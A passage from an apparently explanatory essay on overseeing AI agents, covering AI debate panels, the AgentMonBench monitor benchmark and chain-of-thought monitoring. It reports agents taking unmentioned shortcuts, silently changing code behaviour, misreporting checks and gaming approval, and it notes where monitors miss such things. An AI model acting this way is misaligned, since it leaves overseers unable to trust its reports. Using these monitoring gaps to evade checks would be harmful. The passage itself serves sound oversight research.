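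Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that this concern is justified. Discussing a debate did not make panels of seven copies of one model more accurate (50.9% right before, 48.1% after), but it did help panels that combined models from several companies (58.3% before, 64.3% after). In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The mixed panels also used varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

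There is less evidence from people. In the discussions between people and two AI models, each model argued for a different answer, so every participant heard objections to their own view. Accuracy rose by only three points, which could easily be due to chance. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance, including critiques, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, with 2022 work by Saunders and others as an exception.

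A fair test would also have to include critiques of correct answers, since a critic that objects to everything might only make people more suspicious.

### Reports of choices the agent did not mention

Instead of judging the agent's arguments, a monitor can look through its work for decisions that the user never approved. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduce AgentMonBench, a set of software tasks for testing how well AI monitors do this. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

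- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the description intact but changes five behaviours in the code without causing any existing test to fail. One example replaces a check for exact matches with a looser check for similar meaning, which changes what the final score measures.
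- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision behind it.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, to help monitors navigate long records. An ordinary program, without a language model, divides the code or log into small pieces, records the source of each and groups them by activity. A language model then reads the organised version and reports decisions for the user to verify, citing the original evidence. For example, if the agent writes that it cleaned up old sessions, the report can point to the command that deleted saved data.

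The eight models tested still missed a lot. On the real sessions, the best result for citing at least one correct piece of evidence was 61% of cases with the tool and 55% without it. On SilentSwap, the highest score for identifying where the code had changed was 0.605 out of 1. The tool improved most scores but not all, and monitors that found the right evidence did not always identify what the decision implied.

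The monitors also did worst on the longest records, which are the ones people most need help with. On average, three of the models found a correct piece of evidence in 67% of real sessions in the shortest third of records and 42% in the longest third. The tool added about 11 percentage points there.

These are tests of models. People checked the benchmark's answers, agreeing on 93 of the 100 real sessions, for example, but no supervisors used the reports to decide whether to accept an agent's work. The closest test to that was a set of five research tasks in which the researchers connected the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without the tool, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. With it, Codex told the user, for example, that its successful checks of an online service had only reread stored responses without contacting the service.

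The researchers adapted all five cases from known problems, so the cases cannot show how often the tool would raise needless alarms. But users can check the reports against the record, which is often not possible with debates. A user who reads that the checks used stored responses can open the record and confirm it without trusting Codex or the monitor.

### Explanations as evidence and the need for other checks

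In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The figures from Google's training run support this position, but they also show that the two kinds of evidence from a trace are unequal.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 solutions, and 1% of honest solutions also contain a remark that looks like an admission. The shares of unmentioned shortcuts come from the start and end of Google's run.

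| | 11.2% unmentioned | 36.4% unmentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortcut if the reasoning mentions one | 91% | 88% |
| Chance of a shortcut if it does not | 1.2% | 3.9% |

An apparent mention of a shortcut is almost as informative as before, so the reasoning is still worth reading. But reasoning that mentions no shortcut is much less reassuring than it was. If a missed shortcut does 50 times as much harm as a needless check, the supervisor should check any solution with more than about a 2% chance of a shortcut. By that standard, she could safely accept every solution with clean-looking reasoning at the start, but should check all of them at the end.

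She cannot learn which column applies to her agent by reading more reasoning, so she has to check some of the clean-looking solutions by other means. If the second column applies, a thorough check of 100 of them chosen at random would find about four shortcuts on average, and would find none only 2% of the time. Most of the hidden shortcuts would remain, but she would learn how far to trust reasoning that mentions no shortcut. The check would also reveal a change like the one in Google's run, even as the reasoning appeared to improve.

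An agent's explanation cannot change the result of an independent check, which is the argument for relying on such checks alone. But they find only what someone thought to look for, as the programs that passed every student's tests show. They also cost more, and an agent's account can show where to spend the money. If the agent says that three trials decided the dose, an expert can start by checking those three. The supervisor should then choose some checks without regard to the account, because an agent that had learned to win approval would direct her to its strongest evidence.

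The hospital manager could pay a pharmacologist to compare 20 of the 400 studies, picked at random, with what the agent recorded about them. If the agent had skipped 60 files that would not open, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had skipped only four, the chance would be about 19%, even if those four were decisive. A simple program that compared the list of 400 studies with the files the agent had opened would find all four, regardless of what the agent wrote in its report.
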